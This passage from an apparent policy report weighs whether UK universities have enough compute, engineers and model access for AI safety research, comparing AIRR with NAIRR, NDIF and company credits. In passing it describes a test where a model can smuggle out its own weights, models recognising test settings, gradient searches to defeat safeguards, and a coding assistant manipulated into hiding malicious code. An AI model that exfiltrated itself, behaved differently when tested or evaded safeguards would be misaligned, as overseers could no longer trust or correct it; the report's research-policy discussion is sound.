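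Outsiders can also reuse a company's tests without repeating its experiments. O'Brien and colleagues took one test, which asks a model about its goals, from the Anthropic study. They took another from Golechha, Black and Bloom, in which a customer-service model can smuggle out its own weights if it agrees to run a malicious database command.

### Running a trillion-parameter model in Bristol

Several open-weight models have around a trillion parameters. Suppose a group downloads one with 1.05 trillion, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each. The weights take up 1,050 GB, and an Isambard-AI node has 384 GB of GPU memory:

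1,050 GB ÷ 384 GB ≈ 2.7

The weights alone therefore need three nodes, or 12 GPUs. That leaves about 100 GB for the model's working data, which grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations it handles at once. A group testing the model on long documents would probably want a fourth node, which would raise free memory to almost 490 GB.

A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU hours would keep three nodes running for 35 days, or four nodes for 26 days, which is enough for a substantial study of the model's answers and activations.

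Retraining the model is much harder. Changing all of its weights takes 16,800 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, or 44 nodes, and a Gateway award would last only 57 hours on that many. Researchers often avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones, which takes far less memory. But they cannot assume this would have the same effect as full retraining, so some questions still need the larger machine.

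### Is a four-month lag small enough?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Even if that is right, safety researchers may still need the companies' models.

Academic researchers can study many safety questions using open models. A group studying how backdoors form, or whether activations reveal deception, does not need the newest model. Work on open models can even expose faults in closed ones. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers used an open model to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

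However, Epoch AI's estimate compares models' capabilities, not their behaviour. Two equally capable models may differ greatly in how often they deceive users because their developers post-trained them differently. A fault found in an open model is therefore a reason to check Claude for it, but not evidence that Claude has it.

Safety methods may not work on other models either. O'Brien and colleagues' "quarantine" method worked less well on other sizes of the same NVIDIA model, so it could easily fail on another company's model with different training data.

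Researchers also cannot use an open model to study the protections a company puts around its own models, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Open-weight models are good enough for learning how training causes a behaviour and for developing ways to detect it, but researchers have to test a particular commercial system to find out whether it is safe.

### What outputs cannot show

Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access to an AI model. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs to the model and sees only its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access includes the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documents and results of the company's own tests.

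Of the 14 model evaluation techniques on one list, a tester can use four with black-box access and ten with white-box access. The other four require outside-the-box access. A university with AIRR time and an open-weight model can therefore use ten of the techniques on that model, but it cannot use all ten on the models that most people use.

White-box access lets testers use gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the model's response. They can then search systematically for an input that defeats the model's safeguards, while testers with black-box access have to rely more on trial and error. Fine-tuning can also reveal dangerous abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

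Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Testing its outputs can prove that it does this, but no finite number of tests can rule it out. A tester with access to the model's activations could train a program to predict the user's stated politics from them. If the program failed, that would be some evidence that the model was not using the information, though not conclusive evidence, since a better program might succeed.

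More compute helps little if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, since asking it more questions could still produce misleading answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Examining a model's activations might help, but researchers have yet to show that this works reliably on the most capable models.

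This is why access to companies' models can matter more than compute. Access can also reduce the compute a university needs. If a company let outside researchers run experiments on its model through a special interface, the model would stay on the company's servers, and a university group might hardly need Isambard-AI.

A reply to this argument, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), treats black-box access as the minimum that companies should provide. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and measure what the system does. Broader access could expose trade secrets or help attackers. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum may still be too little for a rigorous audit. They differ mainly in emphasis and in how much extra risk a company should accept for a better test.

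Full access may sometimes add little. In the Oxford study of activation monitors, a model's preference between two answers was almost as informative as its activations, and a company could share that preference without revealing the model's weights. Deliberate deception might be harder to detect from such preferences.

### Who gets access, and what the companies fear

In 2026 outsiders still depended on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they often get only black-box access. The exceptions it describes, none of them a university, are AISI, its American counterpart and two non-profit organisations, METR and Apollo Research.

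Even these organisations may have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that AISI and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access, with full information about training, when a new model is much more capable. Casper is one of the five researchers who made this proposal, so it develops his earlier argument more than it provides independent support.

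The companies' first concern is security. Someone who can fine-tune a model and inspect its filters learns how to get around its protections, and could misuse that knowledge or leak it. Evaluators sometimes use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, which a malicious evaluator could use in a cyberattack. Even limited information can reveal more than a company intends, and researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design.

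Companies also have commercial worries. An evaluator who works with several companies might carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Supervising outsiders takes up staff time and could delay a release. Casper and colleagues add that a thorough audit might uncover poor risk management and damage a company's reputation or expose it to legal claims, a concern companies are less likely to state publicly.

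Other industries have found ways to manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under strict rules. An AI company could let researchers work in a secure room on its premises. It could also give them a mock version of the model to develop an experiment on, then run the finished experiment on the real model. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors might leak less than employees, because AI companies regularly hire one another's staff.

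These measures are not complete solutions. Casper and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for serious research. Some combinations of activations and weights would let a user reconstruct part of the model.

The companies also have stronger objections to opening models to hundreds of university groups than to admitting a few professional auditors. Universities have visitors, students and shared computers, and many would struggle to meet a company's security standards. A remote interface would reduce that problem. But academics also need to publish, and a company that controls access could require them to keep an embarrassing result confidential. An access scheme for universities would have to settle publication rights in advance.

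### Engineers and their pay

A research engineer writes and maintains the software for an experiment. On Isambard-AI, the job might include adapting programs to Arm processors, splitting a model across several nodes and making sure a failed run can restart. Casper and colleagues note that finding the right settings for fine-tuning often takes weeks or months. A group without an engineer may therefore spend much of a three-month Gateway award learning how to run its experiments.

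An engineer's annual cost can be about as much as a project's computing. Suppose a university spends £90,000 a year on an engineer, including pension and overheads. Priya's study of deceptive models needs 100,000 GPU hours, which cost the public about £94,000 at the earlier estimate of 94 pence an hour. AIRR would provide the GPU hours but not the engineer, though a grant from a programme such as AISI's Alignment Project might pay for one.

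Universities also compete with AI companies for these people. Anthropic paid the human researchers in its August study $150 an hour. At that rate, a full-time year of about 1,650 hours would come to almost $250,000. Rates for a few hours' work are usually higher than salaries, so this overstates the difference in pay, but it may still help explain why an engineer with safety experience might not choose a short university contract.

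British universities have little spare money. Bridges (2026) reports in *Policy update* that UK universities lost £6.2 billion on research grants in 2023–24 because the grants paid less than the research cost. In a survey of finance leaders at 74 English universities, 35.6% said they were reducing support for research facilities and equipment. The survey covered research in general, so AI safety groups may have fared better or worse. But free GPU hours are less useful to a department that is cutting the support staff its researchers rely on.

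Central support has also been limited. In January 2025 UKRI warned applicants for early access to AIRR that it could not yet offer the range of help they might expect from a national computing service. The Bristol team has grown since then, but so has the number of users. AI agents can now do some of an engineer's work, and may help small groups most, provided someone can recognise the agents' mistakes.

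### Paying for data, and waiting for an award

Many safety studies use a commercial model to write training documents or grade answers. O'Brien and colleagues generated about 1.8 billion tokens of training documents. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the final text alone would cost $18,000. The total would be higher, because they produced the documents in several stages and also used models as judges. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them credits for this work, but an AIRR award includes no similar credits.

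A university group could instead have an open-weight model on Isambard-AI write the documents, if the quality was good enough. Using the same model to write and judge them could also introduce unnoticed errors, since the model may rate its own mistakes as correct.

Delays are also a problem because models change every few months. AI Open Access projects could start no sooner than five weeks after the deadline, so a group that chose an open model on deadline day would finish a six-month project more than seven months later. If the model was already four months behind the closed ones, it would be almost a year behind by then.

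This matters less for basic questions about training than for tests of current systems. If a group is also waiting for a salary grant, UKRI could let it delay the start of an approved project until the staff are in place.

### What other schemes provide

The closest American equivalent to AIRR is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It offers computing time along with datasets, models, software and training. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports 28 private contributors, and Government Executive (2026) names NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. The pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

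The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into a long-term programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, to run an operations centre (SDSC, 2026). According to NSF, the centre will coordinate NAIRR's resources, run its website, and train and support its users. Many AIRR users also need such services. Congress has not given NAIRR a permanent legal basis, although a group of senators reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026.

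NAIRR is for researchers, teachers, students and small businesses in the United States. NSF does not describe any share of its resources as reserved for safety research, but it has supported relevant projects. In one, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into hiding malicious code in programs that look normal.

NSF does not expect to match the companies' largest systems. Ellen Zegura, a senior official at the agency, said it would be "priced out" of the very highest end but wanted researchers to be "in shooting distance", according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*.

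The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is more specialised. It runs large open-weight models and lets researchers inspect and change their activations over the internet. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* describes a $9 million NSF award to Northeastern University to set up NDIF using a supercomputer in Illinois. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on a model that is already loaded. *NNsight and NDIF* explains that this lets many people share the same model and GPUs.

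NDIF is free, and its models are "open for public use", according to NDIF's *Get Started*, so researchers in Britain can apparently use it. One of the largest is Llama 3.1 405B, which is featured in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. Its weights would take 810 GB at 16 bits each, which would require three nodes of Isambard-AI. A British group could use NDIF to test an idea before applying for GPU hours. But Meta released that model in July 2024, so a group that relied on it would be much more than four months behind the companies.

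NDIF's developers also see it as a template for access to closed systems. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* proposes a middle way between publishing a model's weights and showing only its answers, in which researchers study the model's internals without receiving its weights. Frontier companies don't have to adopt this approach, and the security problems that Casper and colleagues describe would still apply.

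The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, has provided a computing cluster for safety researchers. It had 256 A100 GPUs when it opened in 2023, enough for 2.2 million GPU hours a year. That is less than 5% of Isambard-AI's capacity, and the chips are older, but it is 22 times what Priya needs. She would also not have had to compete with cancer or nuclear fusion researchers for time on it.

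OpenAI has offered researchers up to $1,000 of credits, and Anthropic has given credits to people working on safety. At $10 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 100 million tokens, about one-eighteenth of the text that O'Brien and colleagues generated. The credits are useful for small tests of a model's outputs, but they do not usually include access to its weights or activations, and the company decides who receives them.

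| Scheme | Size | Who can use it | Reserved for safety | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | More than 800 projects since 2024 | US researchers, teachers, students and small businesses | No share announced | Becoming a long-term programme |
| NDIF | $9 million award, models of up to at least 405 billion parameters | Anyone with a free key | No, but designed for studying models' internal workings | Running |
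| Center for AI Safety cluster | 256 GPUs in 2023 | Approved safety researchers | All of it | Current size and availability unconfirmed |
| Company credits | Up to $1,000 from OpenAI, varying amounts from Anthropic | Researchers the company approves | Yes at Anthropic, one of several topics at OpenAI | Current terms unconfirmed |

AISI has the only known share of AIRR reserved for safety research. The government could reserve another for universities without buying any chips, but giving universities better access to models would take more work. *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science* (Collins, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory opened an inference service for American researchers in May 2026. BriCS is preparing one for Isambard-AI. If the BriCS service provided activations as well as text, many safety groups could share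 a single loaded copy of a large open-weight model.
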